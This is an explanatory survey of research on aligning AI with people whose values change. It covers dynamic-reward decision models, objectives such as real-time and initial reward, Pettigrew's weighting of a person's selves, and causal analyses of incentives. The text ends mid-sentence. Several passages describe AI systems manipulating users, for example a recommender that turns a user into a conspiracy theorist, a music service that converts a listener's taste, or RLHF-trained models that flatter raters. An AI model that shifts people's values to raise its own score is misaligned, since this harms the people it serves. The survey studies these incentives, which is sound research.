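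Kanwal and Tran's layered account, which runs from short-term wants through goals and identity to abstract values, would record Tom's craving and his wish to be a healthy person, and treat both as his. Some economists model such conflicts as an interaction between a person's short-term self and long-term self. Others allow people to have preferences about which options they face, so that Tom can prefer a bowl of only apples to a bowl of apples and chocolate. If he always chose what was best for him, the extra option could not harm him.

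A developer could settle such conflicts by always giving priority to the deepest layer, but abstract values such as security and achievement are too general to determine what anyone should eat.

### What a utility function leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target of alignment, however carefully engineers collect them. They argue that ranking options, or scoring them with a utility function, loses part of what people value.

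A utility function omits, among other things, the reason for the ranking. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. An AI that lacks this connection may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It also cannot work out what she would think of a new treatment that prevents flu without an injection. De Font-Reaulx argues that people use such connections to predict one another's values in situations that have never arisen. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom.

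Some values are also hard to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. If they did consider them equally good, a slightly higher salary on one side would settle the choice, but it may not. A utility function has to assign each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

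Incomparable values would be a problem for the assistance game, in which the robot is uncertain about the human's objective θ but certain that there is one. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), if some values really cannot be compared, the true utility function that the robot is trying to estimate does not exist. More observations would not help, because the robot uses them only to work out which utility function the person has, not whether they have one.

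Finally, people often think using concepts such as health, honesty and beauty, which philosophers call thick because they both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the recipient was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by several such concepts, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then decides. Tom might judge a snack by pleasure and by health, and have no settled way to trade one off against the other.

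Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider reward functions adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. They also accept that every way of representing preferences has to balance detail against ease of use. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is uncertain about the user's values, leaves hard choices to the user, and lets the user's values develop in acceptable ways without manipulating them. They think society should decide together what this ideal requires, which would include deciding which ways of developing are acceptable.

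### Richer models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose "thick models of value" to fill this gap. They object that anything can affect preferences, including addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Written lists of values have a similar weakness, because people often add political slogans to them.

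A thick model restricts what can count as a value without choosing people's values for them. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction. A model can require a value to be part of living well and not just a means to it, which would exclude acquiring wealth. It can require a connection to real life, such as the person having reached the value by struggling with a moral decision. It can require that a value remain useful across many situations, as honesty does. Or it can require a new value to improve on an old one, perhaps by correcting an error or omission.

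Moral graph elicitation puts some of this into practice. A chatbot interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but not that the interviews uncovered values they already held, since the chatbot may have suggested some of them.

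Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". They list as open questions whether values elicited in this way can reliably guide an AI's behaviour, and how to tell moral assistance from subtle manipulation. They also give no rule for cases where the restrictions conflict. They want to separate values from mere tastes, which might exclude Tom's chocolate. But if a small pleasure in a hard afternoon is part of living well for Tom, the chocolate may express a value. Deciding which description is right requires another normative assumption.

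### Whether a person's deepest values ever change

Some people who debate alignment online argue that a person's deepest values do not change. They distinguish terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which serve as means to something else. In their view, an apparent change in values is a change in means, or in beliefs about which means work. For example, they say that people's preferences about how to organise society should change over time, so those preferences are not terminal. The terminal value is a meta-preference about how they should change. If this is right, an AI only has to learn a person's terminal values, and most value drift is no threat to alignment.

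De Font-Reaulx provides a formula that shows how this could work, although he does not claim that terminal values are fixed. The value V of an outcome o is

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Here r(o) is what the outcome o is worth in itself, and Impact is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, given the person's beliefs. Suppose having the flu is worth minus 10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and she believes that vaccination reduces her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. If she sees no value in vaccination itself, it is worth 2 to her. If she later believes that it reduces the risk only to 29 per cent, it is worth 0.1 and she may stop getting vaccinated. Her attitude to vaccination has then changed without any change in her attitude to illness.

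The formula also allows r to change. The online argument identifies terminal values partly as the ones people do not want to change, but people can lose values they want to keep. A parent would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their child, but it might still work if they were forced to take it. The argument's supporters accept that real people are not coherent enough to have immutable terminal values, so it is better understood as advice to identify and protect one's deepest values. Others reach a similar position by measuring drift against idealised values. By that measure, a person has drifted if a cosmic ray altered their brain, but not if a good moral argument changed their mind.

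Their opponents reply that there may be no fixed core to protect. They think that a person's values are patterns in how they judge and act in particular conditions, and that idealised values are a product of our theories. Some of them conclude that no value is worth preserving against drift. This does not follow, because every value has causes in someone's history, and a person can know that their kindness came from their upbringing and still want to remain kind.

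Research on how people form preferences gives the opponents some support. Kanwal and Tran draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that people do not choose their goals in advance but develop and adjust them while acting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people can change their values deliberately, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better. But the evidence that adults' most abstract values change is weaker, and a defender of fixed values can always reinterpret a change. If someone learns to love opera, the defender can say that she valued beauty all along and has found a new source of it.

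Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any fixed reward function can be paired with one planner that fits the person's behaviour before the apparent change and another that fits it afterwards. Behaviour alone therefore cannot settle whether the core is fixed. Moving the core to a more abstract level also makes it less useful. For example, the fact that a user values beauty does not determine whether an assistant should book the opera or a museum.

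### What counts as drift under each answer

Suppose that a year later Tom eats an apple every afternoon and no longer wants chocolate. If his values are his choices, they have changed. If his values are what he says they are, and he always said he would rather eat apples, they have stayed the same and his behaviour now matches them. If his values are his considered values, whether they have drifted depends on why he switched. They have drifted if he already knew about the sugar and came to care more about his health, but not if he switched because he learned about the sugar from the label.

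On the layered account, one of Tom's short-term wants has changed, and perhaps his identity has too, if he now sees himself as someone who looks after his health. The developer still has to say which layers matter. Under a thick model, Tom's values might not have changed at all if he wanted a small comfort in the afternoon and now gets it from an apple. Those who believe in a fixed core would say he has found a better means to the same end, while those who reject it would probably count any lasting change in how he chooses as a change in his values.

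The answer also affects how a developer would judge an assistant that had spent the year urging Tom to eat apples. If Tom's choices count as his values, the assistant changed his values, but if his deepest values are fixed, the developer can say that it only taught him how to satisfy them. The developer could say the same about almost any other influence on him.

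## Choosing the moment whose values count

A developer who has decided which of a person's attitudes count as values must still decide which moment's values to use. Alice wanted a strict diet in January and a burger in June. Even a complete record of her considered values in both months would not settle which month's values her assistant should follow. The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues makes this choice explicit.

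### A decision model in which the person changes

A DR-MDP has five parts. The set of states S, which describe the world outside the person, and the set of actions A carry over from the ordinary Markov decision process. The other three parts allow the person to change:

- Θ, the set of cognitive states the person could come to be in;
- T, a transition function, which gives the probability of each combination of next state and next cognitive state;
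- R_θ, a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ.

The transition function is written

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The conditions include the AI's action a at step t, so the AI can change the person as well as the world. Each reward function scores every possible step, including those where the person is in a different cognitive state. January Alice's reward function therefore scores burgers in June, and June Alice's scores the salads she ate in January.

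Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all these reward functions and how the person moves between them. No real system knows this, but the assumption strengthens their argument, because the difficulties they find remain even with perfect knowledge of the person.

Their main example concerns Bob, who can be in a natural or an influenced cognitive state. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. The two Bobs score the AI's actions as follows:

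| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, even at times when he would believe them, while influenced Bob wants to see them even at times when he would have stopped believing them. Over three steps, natural Bob gives 30 points to an AI that does nothing and -300 to one that always shows him the theories. Influenced Bob gives -300 to the AI that does nothing and 300 to the one that always shows him the theories.

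No policy is best for both Bobs, which makes the DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous*. In general, a DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. If B_θ is the set of policies that are best by R_θ, this means that the sets for all the cognitive states have no policy in common:

$$\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta}B_\theta=\varnothing$$

A change in values does not always produce this ambiguity. If January Alice gave a salad 9 points and a burger 2, and June Alice gave them 5 and 4, her values would have changed, but the assistant could serve both Alices by ordering the salad.

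Treating Alice's cognitive state as one more fact about the world doesn't avoid the question of whose scores count. A single reward function could give a burger minus ten points when she is in her January frame of mind and three points when she is in her June one, but that already answers the question by having the Alice who eats each dinner score it. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has chosen an answer, the DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, if necessary by adding the whole history to the description of the state, so the hard part is making the choice.

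A developer also cannot determine from the model alone which moment's values should count. Carroll and colleagues describe a second user, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or leave her alone. Tired Diana gives minus 100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone, while energised Diana gives 100 to a nudge and minus 100 to being left alone. Apart from the labels, this model is the same as Bob's. Yet many people would side with natural Bob, who has not yet changed, and with energised Diana, who has. A rule based only on scores and transitions cannot favour both.

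One could object that the model is incomplete because it omits whatever makes conspiracy theories a worse influence than exercise. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument partly relies on this omission, but reply that engineers are unlikely to capture everything relevant, especially if they have to express it as rewards. It is also unclear whether energised Diana's preferences should take priority, since tired Diana may have good reasons for wanting to rest.

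### Four answers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could maximise, several of which try to limit its influence on the person. The four simplest differ only in which self scores each step:

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad U_{\text{privileged}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

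**Real-time reward** scores each step by the values the user holds at that step. This is attractive because the self with those values is the one who lives through the step. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because natural Bob evaluates it, but each later one scores 100 because influenced Bob does. Over H steps the total is 100H − 200, against 10H for doing nothing. With two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. With three, showing him the theories scores higher, 100 to 30, and the gap widens with each further step. An AI with a horizon of more than two steps therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one, although he objected at the start.

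Defending real-time reward's result on the grounds that influenced Bob gains more than natural Bob loses assumes that the numbers are right, that the two Bobs use the same scale, and that it makes sense to add their scores. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, adding the scores favors influencing the person even though both of the person's selves prefer the AI to do nothing. The first self gives 5 points to the AI doing nothing and 0 to its influencing the person. The second self, which exists only after influence, gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

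The AI acts against the wishes of both selves only because the second one gives higher scores. Subtracting 20 from all the second self's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but removes the reason for influencing the person. Whether the AI should change someone can thus depend on how generously their future self scores outcomes. Natural Bob could also exploit this by exaggerating his objection until it outweighed everything influenced Bob might gain, and influenced Bob could respond by exaggerating his enthusiasm.

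**Final reward** scores the whole history by the values the person holds at the end. People often understand their lives better in retrospect, but this objective leaves an AI even freer to change them. In Bob's case, it favours influence even when the horizon is a single step. One conspiracy theory turns him into influenced Bob, who gives it 100 points, whereas natural Bob would have given 10 for being left alone. Natural Bob's initial objection does not count at all under this objective.

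A person's hindsight can be a poor guide even when nobody has manipulated them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. A child she conceives now is extremely likely to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but a child she conceives in three months is not at risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange them for any other. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but few people would consider that a good reason to conceive now.

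In another of his examples, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, and she will regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the book disappointing and wish she had never begun. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it.

**Initial reward** scores everything by the values the person holds at the start. An AI can still have a reason to influence the person, even though later values don't affect the score. If Bob starts out in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, showing him conspiracy theories scores 300 points over three steps, while doing nothing scores −300. The AI therefore keeps him as he is. If some chance event returned him to his natural state, the AI would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist despite his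 new objections.

This is a form of lock-in. Relearning Bob's values at regular intervals might not solve the problem, because influenced Bob would say each time that he wants to continue. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the first meeting. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if the client would have come to question them.

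**Privileged reward** uses one cognitive state, θ*, that the developer has chosen as the right one. If the developer chooses natural Bob, the AI leaves him alone, and if the developer chooses influenced Bob, it shows him conspiracy theories. The chosen state can be one the person could never be in, as in coherent extrapolated volition. This objective works well if the developer chooses the state well, but it includes no method for choosing it.

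Real-time and initial reward can also cause trouble without any disturbing content. Carroll and colleagues work through a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare soup, where a human and a robot are partners. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and the human comes to prefer whichever job they do more. Suppose the human starts by caring only about plates. Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates until the human gives up and carries onions, because someone who enjoys onions has three enjoyable tasks per soup instead of one. Under initial reward, the robot has a reason to keep the human away from onions, in case the human starts to like them.

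### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can also favor leading a person into a life they would dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

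Under initial reward, the assistant pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because the initial Derek, who set its target, wanted to be a poet. The later Derek scores his life at minus 10 points per step. Even a score of minus 1,000 would not change what the assistant does, because his scores do not count. Serving a person's initial values can therefore be arbitrarily bad by the standards of the person living with the result. The assistant also changes Derek's values, although it gains nothing from the change itself.

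A second example gives a person's scores both before and after an AI changes what he wants. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, and he scores this situation at minus 1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. The original Charlie scores this result at 0, the best score available, but the anxious Charlie scores it at minus 5. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat implausible.

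Derek's case is less clear than Charlie's, because he said from the start that he would accept being unhappy. Someone who thinks achievement matters more than happiness could argue that the assistant helped him. But he accepted the unhappiness on behalf of a later self who would have to live with it and would no longer want the poetry. Under real-time reward, that later self's values count, so the assistant would leave Derek alone.

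Under final reward, the assistant motivates Derek until the last step and then stops, presumably because he then returns to his old ambition and approves of his past years of poetry. The table shows what the assistant does under each objective.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek, starting with his ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self of that step | Shows him conspiracy theories if the horizon exceeds two steps | Leaves him alone |
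| Final reward | The self at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Motivates him until the last step, then stops |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Motivates him throughout |
| Privileged reward | A self the developer chooses | Leaves him alone if the developer chooses natural Bob | Motivates him if the developer chooses ambitious Derek |

Real-time reward works well for Derek and badly for Bob. Initial reward works well for Bob and badly for Derek, but it would fail Bob too if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist.

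### Which training methods resemble which objective

Engineers rarely say which moment's values count, but their training methods may imply an answer. Carroll and colleagues match each of several methods to the objective it most resembles.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning learn to maximise reward over many steps, and that reward is usually clicks or other engagement. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so this resembles real-time reward. A chatbot would also fit if users rated each reply as they received it and engineers trained the chatbot to maximise the total rating over a conversation. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues were not aware of chatbots commonly being trained this way.

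In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a language model's finished answers, and engineers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. RLHF resembles final reward because raters judge each answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. This would help explain why such models flatter people or sound more authoritative than they should, since an answer can earn a high rating by winning over the rater.

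Initial reward resembles a two-stage method in which engineers learn a reward function from a person and then train an AI to maximise it over a long period. It also resembles inverse reinforcement learning, if demonstrating a task does not change the demonstrator. Privileged reward resembles methods that try to correct for people's biases and recover what they really prefer.

These matches are interpretations, and some depend on what counts as a step. RLHF resembles final reward if each word or part of a word a language model produces is a step, but if a whole reply is one step, it resembles an objective that ignores everything after the next step. The matches also rely on the assumptions that the AI can tell which cognitive state a person is in, that people in the same cognitive state change in the same ways, and that training covers the situations the AI will later encounter.

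Where these assumptions fail, the learned reward function blends the preferences of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a privileged reward, though nobody has deliberately chosen the self whose values count. The people who rate a model's answers are also often paid annotators, not its users. An AI trained on their ratings has an incentive to influence the annotators, and its influence on users may be a side effect of that.

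Kanwal and Tran largely accept the matches but object that the model does not distinguish between layers of value. Alice's craving for a burger and her concern for her health go into a single score. A developer who wants to count only Alice's considered values would have to exclude the craving before using any of these objectives.

### Weighing a person's selves together

Each of these objectives lets only one self score a given step. A developer might instead give several selves a say in every step, as philosophers have proposed for people making decisions about their own lives.

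A person's past values may not deserve any weight. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed someone who had always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. If a desire's importance doesn't depend on when he had it, his old ambition still gives him a reason to write poems, perhaps a strong one, since he had it for so long. Few people would accept this. Pettigrew gives a similar example. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in it. On the same day, she receives offers to join a band and to study physics. Most friends would tell her to study physics.

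Parfit also described a case that favours the earlier self. A young Russian nobleman wants to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse it if he ever asks. His wife is then in the same position as Alice's assistant. Parfit doubted that people could escape such conflicts by judging their lives from a timeless point of view, because they make every judgement at some particular time.

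A choice can also change the values used to judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes becoming a parent as a transformative experience, one that a person may be unable to imagine properly beforehand and that may change what they value. Someone deciding whether to have a child therefore seems to lack both a reliable forecast and a settled standard for judging the outcome. Paul argues that such a choice has no rational basis. An AI with records of many thousands of parents might improve the forecast, but that would not settle whether to judge the outcome by the person's present values or by those they would hold as a parent.

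Pettigrew, who struggled for years over whether to adopt a child, thinks a rational choice is possible. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post with the same title as his book, he suggests thinking of oneself as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the collective until the next one takes over. It owes future selves some consideration because its decisions affect them, and it may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

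In the book, Pettigrew gives each outcome o a value equal to the weighted sum of what the selves think of it:

$$U(o)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here u_i is the utility function of self i, and w_i is that self's weight. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected value, using their present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

His example of Aneri's career shows how this works. She can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she would find police work frustrating because it allows little self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joined the police she would probably come to care more about conformity. She would then be slightly happier in the police than she would be in conservation with her present values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her selves score the two careers like this:

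| | Past Aneri | Present Aneri | Future Aneri in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Police | 1 | 3 | 7 |

If the weights are 0.1 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.4 for the future, conservation is worth 6.2 and the police 4.4. If her past self gets no weight, her present self 0.2 and her future self 0.8, conservation is worth 6.0 and the police 6.2. The result also depends on how likely she thinks police work is to change her. If she puts the chance at three in four, and her future self would give police work a 3 if it didn't change her, its expected future score falls from 7 to 6. With the second set of weights, the police are then worth 5.4, so she should choose conservation.

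Changes as large as Aneri's may not be rare. The Open for Debate post cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they move to. Like Aneri, emigrants can foresee such a change before they decide to move.

### Setting the weights

The method gives a definite answer only once the weights are set, and two of Pettigrew's pension examples suggest that no simple rule can set them. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it by then, so it seems sensible to favour his future self's preference. Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now but knows he will regret it when he retires, and many people would favour his present self's preference. Each man would impose his present wishes on an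 older self who does not share them, yet the two cases seem to need different weights.

The philosopher Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this limits the theory's practical use. On Pettigrew's account, rationality requires little more than that the weights add up to one, which doesn't settle what Fernando should do. Pettigrew therefore adds advice about which weights are reasonable, including that people should give more weight to selves who are psychologically close to their present one, for example because they share its memories and values. This supports Fernando's promise, since his retired self is more distant.

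Burri responds by reversing the example. In the published version of the book, retired Fernando would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer to give to charity when she retires. The same reasoning about closeness implies that she should commit her money to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this because it lets people add other considerations when setting the weights, but those considerations then mostly determine the answer. Burri still recommends the book, and doubts that any decision theory could offer much more guidance.

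Carroll and colleagues raise two further objections. First, if people reconsider the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. Fernando's promise works only because it is binding. Otherwise he would sign up today, when he gives most weight to his present self, and cancel later, when he gives most weight to his retired self. Second, the weights may be impossible to separate from the utilities. When natural Bob assigns minus 100 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he has probably already considered that he would enjoy it. Giving influenced Bob a separate weight would then count that enjoyment twice.

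The problem of scale that affects real-time reward also arises here. If Aneri as a police officer scored everything twice as generously as present Aneri does, she would have twice as much influence on the sum without caring any more about her job. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of putting different selves' scores on a common scale.

### Whether a weighted sum rewards changing the person

Pettigrew's theory is for people making their own choices. An AI adviser that used the sum as its objective might still be able to increase it by changing the person it advises.

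Weighting present and future values looks promising at first in Bob's case. Suppose his present self, who is natural, gets weight w and his future self gets the rest. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories is worth −300w + 300(1 − w). Doing nothing is worth 30, because his future self is then also natural and agrees with his present one. With equal weights, showing him the theories is worth 0, so the AI leaves him alone. It shows him the theories only if w is below 0.45, and a longer horizon does not change this threshold. The weighted sum counts natural Bob's objection at every step, whereas real-time reward counts it only at the first.

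This protection is limited because the AI may be able to change how enthusiastic the future self is. If more extreme material made influenced Bob give 200 points per step instead of 100, showing it to him would score −150 + 300 = 150 with equal weights, and the weighting would no longer protect him. Aneri's adviser has a similar incentive even if it recommends the career that suits her. With a weight of 0.4 on her future self, each extra point of future satisfaction adds 0.4 to the sum, whether it comes from a better job or from lower expectations. Only a strong enough objection from her past or present self would cancel the gain.

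A cap on the scores would help. With the first set of weights, the police would be worth more than conservation only if future Aneri gave the job more than 11.5 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at ten. But the cap's effect depends on the weights, and the adviser could still make her easier to please within the scale. Giving future selves no weight would remove the gain entirely. If past selves also had no weight, the sum would equal initial reward, which has the problems of lock-in and Derek's unhappiness.

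Pettigrew's advice to give less weight to distant selves offers some protection against sudden changes. If influenced Bob were so different from natural Bob that he received a weight of only 0.2, showing Bob the theories would be worth minus 180. But an AI that recalculated regularly could avoid this penalty by changing Bob gradually. Each new Bob would be close to the previous one and would become the present self from which the AI measured the next change.

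A developer could also fix the list of selves in advance, so that the AI could not raise an outcome's score by creating a self who favours it. Every self Bob might become would then score every outcome, whether or not that self ever existed. With equal weights, showing him conspiracy theories is still worth 0, but doing nothing is now worth minus 135, because influenced Bob gives it minus 300. The AI would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist partly to satisfy a self who would otherwise never have existed. To prevent this, the developer would have to exclude influenced Bob from the list or give him less weight, and would need a reason for treating energised Diana differently.

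## Why serving changing values can reward an AI for changing them

An AI can often raise its score by changing the person it serves, even when nobody designed it to. Suppose a music service learns to play as many tracks as possible that its listener, Nadia, will like. Nadia likes experimental jazz, but her taste is hard to predict, so she likes only four in ten of the jazz tracks it picks. If she liked chart pop, she would like nine in ten of its pop tracks. Playing her twenty pop tracks in a row would permanently change her taste to pop, although she would like only two of those twenty.

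Over 100 tracks, a music service that plays only jazz to a jazz fan plays 40 that she likes. A service that converts her to another genre plays 2 that she likes among the first 20 and 72 among the remaining 80, for a total of 74. The service therefore scores higher by changing her taste than by serving the taste she had. This happens because its choices affect her taste, some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, and the objective counts the tracks she hears after her taste has changed.

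Nobody has to intend this. Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the number of liked tracks, so if long runs of pop lead to more likes later, it reinforces playing them, even if the service has no concept of taste. Carroll and colleagues observe that a person's changing preferences are another part of the environment that a system has to model, at least implicitly, to maximise its reward.

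Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, make a similar point about prediction. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score better by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard the second as a form of cheating in a news recommender, but they don't object to every system that changes what it predicts. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions, for example, is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts.

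### Influence and the incentive to influence

To say that the service changed Nadia's taste, we need to know how her taste would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI always does nothing. Let ξ^θ stand for the sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁ and so on that a person passes through. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over such sequences when the AI does nothing:

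$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

A policy π *influences* the person's reward function if it leads to a different distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if this inequality holds for every policy that scores highest on that objective. If even one of those policies leaves the natural evolution unchanged, there is no incentive, because the AI can get the highest score without influencing anyone. For example, real-time reward creates an incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist only when the horizon exceeds two steps.

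These definitions cover both good and bad influence. A tutor that gives a pupil a love of geometry influences the pupil. An AI also influences someone when it prevents a change, for instance by keeping Bob away from conspiracy theories his friends would otherwise have talked him into. The size of the effect doesn't matter, so a policy that makes one change of mind slightly more likely counts as influence, as does Nadia's conversion.

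The baseline is harder to apply than to define. A music service that does nothing plays no music, which is not what most people have in mind when they ask how Nadia's taste would have developed on its own. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing a user ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that developers should be more cautious about influence when it is especially hard to say what inaction would be.

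### Control incentives and side effects

Under these definitions, an AI can have an incentive to influence someone even if it gains nothing from the change. Another line of research separates changes that help an AI score higher from changes that are only side effects of its actions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use a graph to identify which variables an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) then precisely defined an incentive to control a variable.

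A causal influence diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility, and nodes for other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. In the diagram of a recommender, the choice of posts affects how often the user clicks, because people click on some posts more than others. The posts also affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks.

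The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its effect on X makes a difference to its utility. Formally, for every optimal policy π*, there is a decision d such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{pa}^D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \text{pa}^D]$$

Here pa^D is what the agent observes before deciding. U is its utility in normal operation, and U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X took the value that decision d would have produced but the agent's actual decision stayed the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender shows a user political posts, which make him angrier, and he clicks on six of them. If he saw the same posts but had the calmer opinions that cookery posts would have given him, he would click on four. Two of the six clicks therefore come from the recommender's effect on his opinions, so it has an instrumental control incentive on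 them.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the utility. The user's original opinions are not on such a path, because nothing the recommender does now can affect them, even though it might benefit if they were different. The result is useful early in a design because it depends only on the arrows and not on any numbers. For the same reason, it cannot show how strong an incentive is, or whether a path that allows an incentive will produce one in a particular system.

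If the agent's best policy changes X but X has no effect on the agent's utility, the change is a side effect and the agent has no control incentive. Derek's later dislike of being a poet is a side effect because his original self sets the AI's score, and the dislike doesn't affect it. Charlie's AI gets him to drink more water by raising his target. That target lies on the path from the AI's action to its score, so by this test the AI has an incentive to control it.

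Carroll and colleagues deliberately count both cases. As an extreme example, they imagine an objective that rewards an AI only for acting at random. An AI following the best policy ignores the person, but its random behaviour may still change how the person's values develop. By their definition this objective creates an incentive to influence, while Everitt and colleagues would call the change a side effect.

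Carroll and colleagues use the broader definition because side effects may be harmful. Much of the work on removing control incentives assumes that accidental changes are usually milder than changes an AI benefits from, and they doubt that this holds in many real settings. Derek's case supports their doubt, since he ends up just as unhappy whether or not the AI benefits from his unhappiness. However, a developer needs the narrower definition to know what an AI will work towards, perhaps in new ways as it becomes more capable. An AI that benefits from users' anger will find new ways to anger them if it can, but it has no reason to if their anger is only a side effect.

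### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, real-time reward creates an incentive to influence the person if the horizon is long enough. Their theorem covers a simple DR-MDP with finitely many states and only two cognitive states. The person starts in θ₀ and moves to θ_Δ only if the AI takes a particular action in a particular state that it can reach. This change is permanent, and the process is deterministic.

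The theorem compares long-run averages. Starting from state s and cognitive state θ, the average real-time reward of a policy π is

$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Let s′ be the state the world is in just after the AI has influenced the person, and let Π₀ be the set of policies that never do so. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

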